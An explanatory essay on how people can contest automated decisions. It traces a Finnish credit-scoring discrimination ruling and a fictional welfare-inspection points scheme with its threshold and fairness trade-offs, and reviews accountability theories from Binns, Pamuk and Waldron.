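# Contesting automated decisions by letting the public follow the steps of the algorithm

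## What does it mean for the public to walk through an automated decision?

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes or largely determines about a person or group. Lenders use such systems to grant or refuse credit, employers use them to sift job applications, and governments use them to administer welfare benefits and immigration. The decision subject, the person the decision is about, often learns little more than the result. Algorithmic accountability is the study of how organisations should answer for the automated systems they use. Some writers in this field propose that citizens be able to follow such a decision step by step from its inputs to its outcome. Citizens could then debate whether the value judgements built into the steps are acceptable.

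### A credit refusal in Finland

In July 2015 a Finnish man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi turned him down. When he asked for a reason, the company first replied that it did not have to justify its decision, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*. It then said it had relied on a rating from a credit scoring service, which used statistical methods to combine data from various databases. The company agreed that such ratings do not consider the individual's own creditworthiness and may seem unfair to an applicant. The man now knew that a computer had scored him but not what information it had used.

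A lender in the United States would have had to tell him more. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, an official commentary by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, and these must be factors it actually considered or scored. But the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". It may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant's residence was too short.

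The man took his case to Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, whose investigation lasted more than a year and found enough information to retrace the decision. Neither Svea Ekonomi's own records nor the credit data file, a register of payment defaults, contained anything negative about him. The company did not ask about his income. Because he had no defaults on record, the scoring system based his score on his place of residence, gender, age and first language. It used population data to calculate the share of each group with a poor credit history and set the points accordingly, so men scored lower than women and Finnish speakers lower than Swedish speakers. His score did not meet the company's criteria, but he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

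Each step in that account raises a question that the company's replies gave him no way to ask, such as why it left out income, or why other people's unpaid bills should count against a man who has none. An American-style letter would have named the four attributes. The names alone would have helped him a lot here, since a lender who gives "gender" as a reason for refusal can expect a complaint. But the letter could still have omitted the direction and size of each attribute's effect, the group statistics behind the points, and the fact that nobody had looked at his finances.

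The ombudsman brought the case before the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, which in 2018 prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000 to enforce the ban. As *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) recounts, the tribunal accepted that checking creditworthiness is a legitimate aim and then examined the attributes one by one. It rejected place of residence because the company had no empirical evidence that general data about an area prove anything about an individual resident's ability to repay. It rejected gender because EU law forbids using it as an actuarial factor in financial services, regardless of the statistics. Age might have been acceptable for young applicants with a short credit history. The tribunal rejected first language because scoring by it would in practice separate people along ethnic lines. The company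 said it would appeal but never did.

### Tracing, explaining, justifying and contesting

The ombudsman pieced together a trace, which is the record that links a decision's inputs, rules, intermediate results, human interventions and outcome. A walk-through means following a trace in order, with each step explained, so that a reader can question each one. The idea has precedents in system design. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes earlier work on a tool for evaluating psychotherapists. The tool's designers wanted the therapists to be able to trace its outputs in order to dispute them.

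A trace has to cover people as well as software. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) treats automated decision-making as a human and technical process that runs from the system's conception through its use and consequences to any investigation. A log of the Finnish calculation alone would have missed that someone had decided, before the man applied, not to use income data. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what decision records must preserve, explains that such material should be kept because nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that no one recorded. It adds that a sufficient record creates neither a right to contest nor a procedure for doing so.

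An explanation is an account of how a result came about. A justification gives reasons why the result, or the rule behind it, is right or acceptable by some standard. The applicant lost points for being a man because men default more often than women. That explains the lost points, but more detail about the calculation will not settle whether a lender may hold other men's defaults against him. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk therefore argues in *Beyond Transparency* that a justification needs a moral, political or legal standard from outside the system. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use "justification" only for the defence of using a model at all, for everyone it might affect, though they acknowledge an opposing view that each decision needs its own reasons.

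A walk-through by itself only explains a decision. Its advocates expect more from it because they think that laying out the steps will expose normative assumptions, the judgements about what is fair, valuable or tolerable that a system's design takes for granted. The Finnish scoring system rested on the assumption that a group's payment record is a fair basis for deciding how to treat one of its members. People who can see that assumption can ask the company to justify it.

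Contesting a decision means challenging it, or the rule behind it, before someone who can change it. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) observe that constitutional due process often requires that people be able to effectively challenge government decisions about them, and that challenges can also reveal systemic errors. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics and found agreement that contestability exists to protect individuals, but no consensus on what it is. They think people need a way to lodge a challenge and a process for reviewing it, as well as an explanation.

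Contestation differs from recourse, which means changing one's own circumstances to get a better result next time. Huang and Grote distinguish the two by whether they aim at a past decision, as contestation does, or a future one. An applicant who learns that one more internship would have secured an interview has recourse. The Finnish applicant had hardly any, because his address was the only thing the system scored that he could change.

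How much of a decision people may challenge is disputed. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) raises the question of whether they may contest only the output that concerns them, or also the decision rules and how developers derived the model. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) presents a formal scheme that helps to separate these possibilities. Suppose a bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Let y = 1 if an applicant would repay, let x be the applicant's true characteristics, and let p(x) be the probability of repayment given x. The bank picks a threshold τ and intends to lend whenever p(x) > τ. However, it does not know p and does not always know x. It has an estimate p̂ from a statistical model and recorded characteristics x̃, which may contain mistakes, so in practice it lends whenever p̂(x̃) > τ.

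A refused applicant can then object that she would have repaid, which would make the decision wrong by the bank's own aim. She can also object that the model or the data were wrong about her, which would make it wrong by the bank's own threshold. Both objections hold the bank to principles it already accepts, and Freiesleben and colleagues analyze only objections of this kind. They point out that people may also dispute the principles themselves, for instance by arguing that a school's threshold for accusing students of cheating allows too many false accusations. The proposal for public walk-throughs is mainly about disputes over principles. The Finnish tribunal objected to the choice of factors, and its objection would have stood even if the system had calculated every point correctly.

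### Written rules and learned models

How easily people can follow an algorithm's steps depends on where the steps came from. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, defines an algorithm as a sequence of computational steps that transform input into output. In a system of written rules, people write those steps. A benefits office might program a computer to compare a household's income with a limit, subtract an allowance for each child and pay the difference. An official can point to the line that produced a given amount, and usually to the regulation it is based on.

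In machine learning, developers choose a body of past cases and an outcome to predict, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, which are its numerical settings, until its predictions fit those cases well. Nobody writes the steps from input to output. Pamuk notes that such models can contain thousands to millions of parameters. Their output is typically a probability or a score, which either goes into an automated decision rule or serves as advice to a human official. The decision rule may be as short and readable as "refuse below 600", even though the model's own programmers can't follow the calculation that produced the score.

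The division between written rules and learned models is not always sharp. Binns (2017) notes in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* that some learned models, such as decision trees, are small enough to read. Svea Ekonomi's scoring combined features of both, since its numbers came from population data but its method can be described in a sentence. Binns also argues that both kinds of system embody assumptions that people may reasonably dispute. Written rules reflect how their designers see the world, and learned models can also absorb injustice from past cases.

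### Who owes an account, and to whom

Binns takes a definition of accountability from the work of Mark Bovens and others on public administration. Party A is accountable to party B for its conduct if A is obliged to justify that conduct to B and may face some sanction if B finds the justification inadequate. Binns gives the example of a bank whose automated system has refused a loan. The customer demands a justification, and the bank describes how its system works and why it suits the purpose. If the customer rejects this justification, the bank may have to revise the decision, hand it to a human employee or face a penalty. Binns argues that the customer should judge the justification by principles that all reasonable citizens could accept.

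By this definition, a company that publishes every step of its system is not accountable to readers who can do nothing about it. The definition also presupposes that both parties recognise the obligation, which they often do not. Johnson, who uses Bovens's own version with its "actor" and "forum", treats such disagreement as a sign that an accountability practice is still forming. Svea Ekonomi is a good example. The company first denied that it owed the applicant a justification, and after the ruling its country manager maintained that no outside body should be able to define credit criteria. The applicant could not impose a sanction, so a tribunal had to.

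Johnson adds that one actor may answer to several forums at once. For automated decisions, at least three audiences have different needs, which is why *Transparent to whom?* treats the identity of the audience as a key and neglected question. The decision subject wants to know whether the facts about her are right, what counted against her and where to object. She needs her own inputs and results in plain words, and according to Huang and Grote, she bears the burden of detecting an error in the decision.

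An expert reviewer, such as an auditor, a regulator or an ombudsman's investigator, must establish whether the system works as its owner claims, which takes documentation, test results and often the data. Huang and Grote describe a division of labour in which experts produce the evidence that a model is reliable, while decision subjects and the wider public are entitled to assurance that this evidence exists and meets proper standards.

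Members of the public have no case of their own to contest. They want to judge whether the rule is acceptable for everyone it applies to, so they need to know what the system is for, what it assumes and how it spreads benefits and burdens, but not what is in any one person's credit file. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju (2023) call for explanations that include the rationales behind developing and deploying a system, which comes close to what the public needs. Pamuk warns that the needs of experts can crowd out those of the public. Technical disclosure gives power to the specialists who can interpret it, many of whom work for the companies that build the systems, and leaves citizens dependent on them.

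The Finnish credit refusal concerned all three audiences. The applicant wanted his credit, and the ombudsman's office had the time and expertise to analyse the scoring. The ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, then made it a public matter by stating that, as far as the office knew, other creditors used similar scoring without assessing individual solvency. Her statement appeared in a release carried by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies.

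### The proposal as a chain of claims

The case for letting the public walk through automated decisions comes down to four claims, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. Organisations can make the steps of an automated decision visible.
2. People can follow the steps once they are visible.
3. Following the steps reveals the normative assumptions in them.
4. Debate about those assumptions can change the decision.

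In Finland something like the whole chain worked, under favourable conditions. The steps became visible only after an official investigation that lasted more than a year. A scheme that awards points for four personal attributes is easy to follow, and anyone who follows it can see its central assumption. It is far less certain that the same approach would work for a model with a million parameters.

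The last claim held in a weaker form. A tribunal applying discrimination law stopped the practice, with little help from public debate, and its order bound only one company. A year later, Finland's data protection ombudsman found that the same company's notices still did not explain the logic of its automated processing well enough for applicants to understand the grounds for a decision. The ombudsman ordered the company to change them, according to *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), a press release that the European Data Protection Board republished. The Finnish Financial Supervisory Authority later reported in *Supervision release 8 April 2026* (2026) that some credit institutions had never checked the criteria in their scoring models against equality law.

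## Where do value judgements enter the steps?

The Finnish lender's main assumption was easy to spot, but most systems contain several assumptions, which enter at different steps and sometimes look like technical settings. The following example, in which the city and all the figures are fictional, takes the steps one at a time. Real authorities have run comparable schemes. Rotterdam used an algorithm to help select benefit recipients for re-examination until early 2022, according to *Re-examining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, a public list of the automated systems that authorities use.

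The fictional city pays benefits to 10,000 people and has overpaid 500 of them. To find them, a computer gives each recipient 2 points for a missed appointment with the benefits office, 2 points for irregular income and 1 point for a recent move. Anyone with 3 points or more gets a home inspection.

One recipient is a woman who cleans offices for an agency. Her hours change from month to month, and so do her wages. She moved to a new flat in the spring. She has kept all her appointments, and the city has paid her the right amount. Her trace is short:

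1. The city's records show a recent move, irregular income and no missed appointment.
2. The computer adds 1 point for the move and 2 for the income, which makes 3.
3. It compares her score with the threshold of 3 and flags her.
4. An inspector visits her home.

Checking the sum takes a few seconds, but the choices the city made before the computer calculated it are harder to check, because each rests on a value judgement.

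| Step | The city's choice | What the choice assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Define an overpayment | Any payment above the entitlement | The city's own mistakes matter as much as a recipient's |
| Select the data | Appointments, income and address | The city may use old administrative records as grounds for suspicion |
| Award points | 2, 2 and 1 | Other people's overpayments are a fair reason to suspect someone who resembles them |
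| Set the threshold | 3 points | One more overpayment found is worth about six more mistaken inspections |
| Act on a flag | A home inspection | A score of 3 is reason enough to enter someone's home |

### From the records to the score

The figure of 500 depends on what the city chose to count. It would have been different if the city had left out small sums, honest mistakes or errors by its own staff. The city could also have looked for people it pays too little, whom the scheme leaves out. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, warn that focusing narrowly on one measured outcome can fall short of the larger goal. They add that people who disagree with the goal will not accept a model just because it serves that goal well.

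The city also needs a way to measure overpayments. If it learns about them from past inspections, it will know most about the kinds of people inspectors visited. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same problem in tools that predict whether a defendant will commit a crime before trial. These tools usually measure crime by re-arrest, so a group whose members the police re-arrest more readily will look more criminal than it is.

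Choosing the data includes deciding how long a person's past should count. The designers of one pretrial tool decided that missed court appearances should stop counting after a certain time, and US credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such limits have little to do with accuracy. An old missed appointment may well help to predict an overpayment, and a city that ignores it has decided that people deserve a fresh start. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania instead wanted to use as much information as possible in its tool for screening reports of child neglect. In *The Devil is in the Details*, its audit of that tool, the American Civil Liberties Union objects that this leaves families no way to escape their pasts.

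Irregular income might add points because a benefit that depends on earnings is easy to get wrong when the earnings keep changing. That is a sensible reason to expect more overpayments, but it also means the cleaner gets 2 points for taking the work she could find. Binns regards it as a nuanced, context-dependent moral question whether an organisation may treat one person according to the aggregate behaviour of others. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that some variables that raised a person's score in Rotterdam's model, such as age, were beyond that person's control, and others, such as financial problems, were the reason people needed welfare.

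The factors the city leaves out affect the ranking as much as those it includes. The cleaner has 3 points, and a neighbour whose only mark is a missed appointment has 2. If the city stopped scoring income, the cleaner would have 1 point and the neighbour would still have 2, so the neighbour would rank as more suspicious although nothing about either person had changed. Mitchell and colleagues make the same point about predictive models in general. Johnson, drawing on earlier work, says that the subjective choices in design include selecting the data, setting the weights and deciding that a model is accurate enough. Developers may make such choices quite casually. The ACLU found a footnote in which the Allegheny tool's creators described their cut-off for selecting variables as "rather arbitrary" and based on "trial and error".

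### The threshold and the inspection

The city could have set the threshold at 4 instead of 3. The choice changes who gets a visit and how many overpayments the city misses.

| | Threshold 3 | Threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 1,400 | 600 |
| Overpaid people among them | 350 | 240 |
| Mistaken inspections | 1,050 | 360 |
| Overpaid people missed | 150 | 260 |

Lowering the threshold from 4 to 3 finds 110 more overpayments but adds 690 mistaken inspections, or about 6.3 for each extra overpayment found. A city that prefers the lower threshold is therefore acting as if missing an overpayment were at least 6.3 times as bad as inspecting someone it has paid correctly, though it may never have stated that judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes the balance between these two kinds of error as an important normative judgement about how bad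 each one is.

People who try to put a number on that judgement get very different answers. For tools that predict reoffending, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that a missed case is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Those figures concern crime and do not carry over to benefits, but if opinions about overpayments varied as widely, some residents would accept a ratio of 6.3 and others would find it outrageous. Using one ratio also means treating all mistaken inspections as equally harmful, although an inspection may be a nuisance for one household and frightening for another. Mitchell and colleagues identify equal harm as a standard assumption in evaluating predictions.

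The averages also make the city's case against the cleaner look stronger than it is. The city could truthfully tell her that one in four flagged people turns out to be overpaid. But of the 800 people who have exactly 3 points, as she does, only 110 are overpaid, or about one in seven. The overall average is higher because it includes people with 4 or 5 points, who are overpaid more often.

Sometimes the budget determines the threshold. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) treats the choice of threshold as a balance between missed cases, the number of interventions and differences between groups, subject to a hard limit on capacity. The decision-maker's ethical priorities determine the threshold when there is plenty of capacity, but otherwise it rises until the number of flags fits the resources. If the fictional city has only enough inspectors for 600 visits, its threshold will be 4 whatever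 its residents think about the ratio. The city then makes the value judgement when it decides how many inspectors to employ.

All of this assumes that a flag leads to an inspection. The city could instead telephone the people it flags and ask for a recent payslip, or offer them help with reporting their earnings. With the same points and threshold, the 690 extra mistakes would then be 690 unnecessary phone calls, and few people would consider that a scandal. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues for this reason that unfairness arises from the decision about how to use a prediction, not from the prediction itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a starker example. If a tool wrongly labels more Black than white prisoners as high-risk, that seems unfair when the label keeps them in prison, but not when it gets them beneficial services. Mitchell and colleagues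 note that mathematical definitions of fairness cannot show whether any of the available actions is acceptable. In pretrial cases, the usual options are release, bail and detention, and a text message reminding the defendant of the court date is often left out.

### Who bears the mistaken inspections

At a threshold of 3, the city inspects 1,050 people whom it has paid correctly. Among correctly paid recipients, it inspects 700 of the 2,800 with irregular income (25%) and 350 of the other 6,700 (about 5%).

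The gap comes from the points table. Someone with irregular income reaches 3 points with any one additional mark, while someone with regular income needs both a missed appointment and a recent move. Raising the threshold to 4 makes the pattern more extreme, because nobody with regular income can score more than 3. All 360 remaining mistaken inspections would then fall on people with irregular income, about 13% of the correctly paid people in that group.

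Whether this is an improvement depends on the measure. The difference between the two groups falls from 20 percentage points to 13, but the ratio, which was about five to one, becomes infinite. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) analysed this effect for public services that go to the highest-ranked categories first until the budget runs out. They assumed that everyone within a category has the same chance, so that no official discriminates against anyone. Differences between groups still arose because the groups were unevenly spread across the categories, and the relative differences could grow without limit as resources became scarcer. Their model allocates benefits, but a city that allocates inspections from the highest score down follows the same procedure.

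The cleaner could not discover any of this from her own trace. It contains three facts about her, a sum and a comparison, and it would look the same whether the city inspected 5% or 50% of correctly paid people with irregular income. Calculating that rate requires counting the people whom the city paid correctly and did not inspect, so even the traces of all 1,400 flagged people would not be enough. A careful reader of the points table can work out that irregular income puts people at a disadvantage, but not how large the disadvantage is.

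The fictional city is assumed to have overpaid 500 people, but a real city would know whether someone was overpaid only if it inspected them. Mitchell and colleagues call this the problem of selective labels. A real city would have to inspect a random sample of unflagged people to estimate how many overpayments it misses and how many correctly paid people it leaves alone.

The group in question may not appear in the trace. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examined a points rule for student grants that used only type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. The rule's unequal effect on students with a non-European migration background went unnoticed for more than ten years, and the auditors needed figures from the national statistics office to measure it.

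### Why fairness measures conflict

If the city decides to treat the two income groups equally, it has to choose what to make equal, and at least three options sound sensible. It could aim for equal precision, meaning that the same share of flagged people in each group turns out to be overpaid. It could aim for equal detection, meaning that it finds the same share of the overpaid people in each group. Or it could aim for equal false-flag rates, meaning that correctly paid people in both groups run the same risk of an inspection.

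Now suppose that 333 of the 500 overpaid people have irregular income and 167 do not, and that the city replaces its points table with a statistical model. In both groups, the model flags 70% of the overpaid people, and 25% of its flags are correct. It therefore correctly flags about 233 people with irregular income and 117 others. Three flags are wrong for every correct one, so it also wrongly flags about 700 people with irregular income and 350 others. These are the same numbers of wrong flags as before, so the false-flag rates are again 25% and 5%, even though the two groups are equal on the other two measures.

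Chouldechova derived the equation behind this result:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false-flag rate, p is the share of the group that is overpaid (its base rate), PPV is the precision, and FNR is the share of overpaid people whom the model misses. In both groups, the precision of 25% makes the second factor 3, and the detection rate of 70% makes the third 0.7. The first factor is 333/2,800, or about 0.12, for people with irregular income and 167/6,700, or about 0.025, for the rest. When base rates differ, groups with equal precision and equal detection rates must have different false-flag rates. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) describes equal precision and equal detection as compatible, but only if false-flag rates are unequal.

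The city could insist on equal false-flag rates instead. A model could still find 70% of the overpaid in each group while wrongly flagging 11% of the correctly paid in each. It would flag 1,400 people and find 350 overpayments, as before. But its precision would be 43% for people with irregular income and 14% for people with a steady wage, so about six in seven flags in the second group would be wrong. An inspector who noticed this would have good reason to take flags against people with irregular income more seriously, which is the kind of unequal treatment the city wanted to prevent.

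Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express a probability. They required scores to be accurate within each group, so that 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3, for example, have the predicted property. They also required people who have the property to get the same average score in both groups, and likewise for people who lack it. A score can meet all these conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. The proof holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to a human official who estimates risks. Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Its critics and defenders had relied on different measures.

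The conflict can be large or small. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) showed that the violations of these conditions, suitably weighted, add up to a fixed total if the scores are accurate for the population as a whole. For yes-or-no outcomes, the total is the model's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between two shares, which in the fictional city are the 67% of overpaid people who have irregular income and the 29% of correctly paid people who do. Better predictions reduce the total, but an adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged only moves unfairness from one measure to another.

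This gives a city that wants to be fair a reason to improve its data, but the city must still choose which violation to accept. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes that practitioners must choose between ethical trade-offs explicitly and in light of the context. A longer list of measures would not help, since *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a model is fair. Philosophers also disagree about which measures matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Hedden holds that, among the statistical measures, fairness requires only that a score mean the same for each group, and Lily Hu replies that no imperfect score can do this for every group a person belongs to. Ben Green and Hu object to calling an incompatibility between statistics an "impossibility of fairness"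 because they think this confuses the statistics with fairness itself.

Their objection partly applies to the fictional city, because the base rates that cause the conflict depend on how the city defines an overpayment. Many overpayments to people with irregular income may be small discrepancies that the next month's calculation would correct anyway. If the city stopped counting those, the base rates of the two groups would move closer together and the conflict would shrink. The first row of the table of assumptions therefore affects how much the choice between fairness measures matters.

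### Three kinds of objection

The cleaner could object to her inspection on three grounds, which call for different evidence and lead to different remedies.

She could say that an input is wrong. Perhaps she never moved, and the city renumbered her street. A rental contract would prove it, so her score would drop to 2 and the city would cancel the inspection. The rule would stay the same for everyone else.

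She could say that the city misapplied its rule. Suppose the records correctly show irregular income and nothing else, but a programming error gives her 3 points instead of 2. She could detect this by independently recomputing her score from the same inputs and published rule. Such errors do occur, and the ACLU mentions a technical glitch that made the Allegheny tool miscalculate risk scores. A programming error probably affects other people too, so the city should rescore everyone.

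Or she could accept the inputs and the sum but object to the rule itself, for instance because nobody should come under suspicion for having irregular work. Her own file helps little here. She needs the inspection rates for both groups, the number of mistaken inspections per overpayment found, and the city's reasons for sending inspectors instead of making phone calls. If she wins, the city has to change the rule for all 10,000 recipients, which the official handling her case probably doesn't have the power to do.

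Her most natural complaint is that the city never overpaid her, which is true but doesn't show that an input was wrong or that anyone misapplied the rule. A threshold of 3 produces 1,050 mistaken inspections even when everything works as intended, and the city can reply that it inspects people to find out whether it overpaid them. Her innocence can only support an objection to the rule itself, that it sends inspectors to too many people like her.

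The boundary between an input and a rule is not always clear. The cleaner's wages might vary by only a few euros a month. If the city counts any variation as irregular income, its record is accurate and she is really disputing the definition, which the points table does not show. A city that does not want to reconsider the rule could still treat her complaint as a data correction, remove the 2 points and close the case.

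## Why should the public be able to judge a decision's assumptions?

The fictional city could close the cleaner's case without defending its rule. Whether that wrongs anyone depends on whether the city owes people reasons for its assumptions, and to whom. Binns argues that anyone who automates decisions owes such reasons, and several later writers developed their own positions by criticising his.

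### Binns's argument from disagreement

Binns claims that nobody can automate a decision without taking sides on contested questions. Some of these questions are about knowledge. Online lenders have found that creditworthiness correlates with how fast people scroll through a website and whether they use capital letters correctly in a form. A lender that scores applicants on these habits assumes that a correlation is good enough even if nobody knows the cause, and that the pattern among past borrowers will hold for new ones. Other questions are about values. Even a data scientist who adjusts a model to remove racial or gender bias has to write a particular view of fairness into the mathematics.

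In Binns's example of the refused loan, the bank could explain where its data came from, defend its modelling assumptions, state its error rates and argue that its threshold is reasonable. It could also describe what it did to avoid penalising groups that have suffered discrimination. But all these reasons rely on standards that the bank accepts and the customer may not. She might doubt that machine learning's past successes prove anything, or that a psychometric test is good science. Binns also imagines a bank that appeals to divine providence, which would not satisfy a customer who doubts that God intervenes in lending.

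Someone's standards have to determine whether a bank's reasons for a decision are acceptable. If the bank applies its own standards, it can approve its own reasons, and accountability becomes a formality. But if the customer's standards prevail, an applicant with unusual enough views could veto even the most accurate and careful system. Binns rejects both options because each lets one party impose standards that the other could not reasonably accept.

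Binns's solution is public reason, the requirement that rules binding everyone be justifiable on grounds all reasonable citizens could accept. The idea goes back to Rousseau and Kant, and John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas revived it in the twentieth century. Binns borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund, in which nobody may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, even if the Pope has direct knowledge of God's will. The justification has to rest on something atheists can accept too, such as equal basic liberty or equality of opportunity. Philosophers developed the requirement mainly for laws, but some extend it to private bodies that hold power over people. Binns relies on that extension because his example is a bank. He concludes that the bank must be able to account for its system's factual and moral assumptions in terms that all reasonable people could accept.

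Binns leaves the list of shared principles open, expecting it to emerge from reflective equilibrium, a process in which people adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. This makes the test better at clear cases than at close ones. If landlords have turned tenants away because of their religion, and a rental agency trains a scoring system on those decisions, the system fails the test for the same reason the landlords did. It is harder to say whether an insurer may charge women less because they drive more safely on average, when the real cause may be a disposition that is more common among women. Binns suggests asking whether a causal link is a plain truth that citizens widely accept, but reasonable people could still disagree about whether the cause matters.

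### Complaints that fail the same test

Public reason requires people who contest a decision, as well as those who make it, to give reasons that everyone could accept. Suppose landlords used to favour tenants of one religion, and the designers of a new scoring system remove this preference from the training data. A tenant who used to benefit now struggles to find a flat. He is worse off, but Binns points out that he can't give such a reason for restoring his advantage.

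*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (2025), a paper in the journal *Bioethics*, takes this restriction much further. It argues that people who publicly call an algorithm biased in order to get it changed are making a moral demand, and that in such settings a demand is permissible only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it. In one of its examples, a bank's algorithm rejects applicants from an ethnic minority more often than other applicants. The difference disappears when the bank compares applicants with the same income, assets, education and credit history, but discrimination in schools, housing and work has left the minority worse off on all of these. Common definitions of bias would classify the algorithm as biased. According to the paper, those definitions presuppose egalitarian views about justice that a libertarian, for example, could reasonably reject.

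Suppose trained staff detect 90% of serious cases of a diabetic eye disease. An algorithm that detects 97% of cases in one ethnic group and 100% in everyone else would improve care for both, so it is acceptable under some theories of justice. If it detected only 89% in the first group, that group's care would fall below the existing standard, and even a libertarian could object.

If reasonable people disagree about the loan system, Binns's test counts against the bank, but the test in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* counts against whoever calls the system biased. The two also differ about what belongs on the shared list, which Binns suggests might include a just distribution of income and wealth. The second test is stricter, and it favours whoever already runs a system because the least demanding reasonable theory always prevails. The cleaner's complaint might still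 pass it, since libertarians have their own reasons to dislike officials entering people's homes.

### Existing law and opaque models

Binns answers two objections. The first is that democratic legislatures have already passed laws against discrimination and misuse of data, so public reason has been applied before any system goes into use. He replies that legislators cannot foresee every way a system might develop, and that a breach may go unnoticed until the owner has to account for the system. In the Finnish credit refusal, for example, the breach of discrimination law came to light only after an ombudsman investigated the scoring. Having to give an account also forces the owner to state the system's goal and the limits on pursuing it. But this reply mostly shows that accountability helps to enforce the law, which is less help to people who object to a system that is legal.

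The second objection is that nobody can account for a model that nobody understands. Binns replies that many systems use fairly simple models, and researchers are developing ways to explain the outputs of complex ones. If a system's owner can still say only that a neural network produced the result, people may decide that the justification has failed by default. He also argues that a system's goal can matter more than how it reaches a particular output. Users of a search engine may care more about whether its designers optimised it for popularity, authenticity or novelty than about exactly how it ranks pages.

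If he is right about goals, people can debate some of the most important assumptions without following any of the algorithm's steps. That works less well for the fictional city, because few people would oppose its goal of finding overpayments. The cleaner objects to the 2 points for irregular income.

### Partisan reasons and accountable agents

Pamuk objects that Binns's test leaves out actual citizens. No justification would satisfy all of them, so theories of this type imagine idealised citizens who reason better than real ones. A bank's lawyers could apply such a test without consulting anyone. Pamuk argues that this makes citizens passive recipients of reasons, when they should be able to act through political channels.

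She prefers to treat justification as something officials do in public. A minister might defend a system by appealing to the values of the governing party, which the opposition does not share. Opponents can use legislative scrutiny, public hearings, the press or protest to question the minister, argue back and, if they can, impose sanctions. This process determines whether the justification counts as legitimate. She thinks officials should defend the system as a whole, including its purpose and its effects on different groups.

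To explain which standards should apply, Pamuk uses a distinction from Waldron's *Accountability* (2014) between two meanings of the word. In forensic accountability, a tribunal assesses someone's conduct against an established norm, as when a court tries a deposed tyrant. In agent-accountability, which Pamuk calls agent-centred, an agent owes an account to the principal he acts for. Waldron's example is an estate agent, whose client can ask what he has been doing, judge it by whatever standards she chooses, and dismiss him.

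The Finnish tribunal practised forensic accountability. It judged the scoring system against discrimination law and did not need to know what the public thought. Pamuk considers this appropriate when officials only apply existing law. But she argues that learned models create new rules with new winners and losers, much like a change to the budget or welfare benefits, so the public should judge them by political standards.

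One of her examples is the algorithm that the UK government used to assign A-level grades after it cancelled exams because of the pandemic. These grades decide university places. The algorithm was not a learned model, and by her account it broke no law. But almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The public condemned the algorithm as one more advantage for private schools, and two senior officials resigned.

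Agent-accountability requires more of officials than publishing documents. An estate agent has to tell his client what he has done, in a form she can understand if at all possible, rather than leave her to find out for herself. Waldron applies the same standard to governments, so a city that buried its points table in a technical annex would fail in its duty even though anyone could look it up. He adds that officials must account for even their wisest conduct, whether or not anyone is considering a sanction. Binns and Pamuk, by contrast, both make sanctions part of accountability.

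Waldron also deals differently with the disagreement that troubled Binns. If he and his wife disagree about what their estate agent should do, they need a procedure for deciding, and he thinks elections give citizens one. Voting suits questions like the fictional city's threshold, for which no shared principle yields a number. But a vote offers the cleaner little protection if most voters have steady wages. Public reason is partly meant to prevent a majority from imposing its contested beliefs on everyone else. Pamuk's approach therefore still needs courts, and she presents political accountability as a supplement to legal challenges over rights.

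### Auditing the shared assumptions

In *Why Moral Agreement is Not Enough to Address Algorithmic Structural Bias*, Paige Benton (2022) doubts the shared principles themselves, pointing out that everyone in a society can agree on a norm that is still discriminatory. Public reason rests on liberal values such as toleration and freedom of conscience, which she argues are not neutral and shut out some ways of life. She adds that people may recognise this harm only in hindsight, so she wants societies to audit their moral assumptions from generation to generation. She also notes that public reason offers no common ground with countries that reject liberal values.

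Her main example is a social media post declaring that Allah is the only God and all others are false. A platform that enforces liberal values might delete it as intolerant, and later generations might regard the deletion as discrimination. This is not a very good example, because deleting the post would misapply Rawls's version of public reason, which lets citizens believe that their own religion alone is true, provided they do not impose it on others by law.

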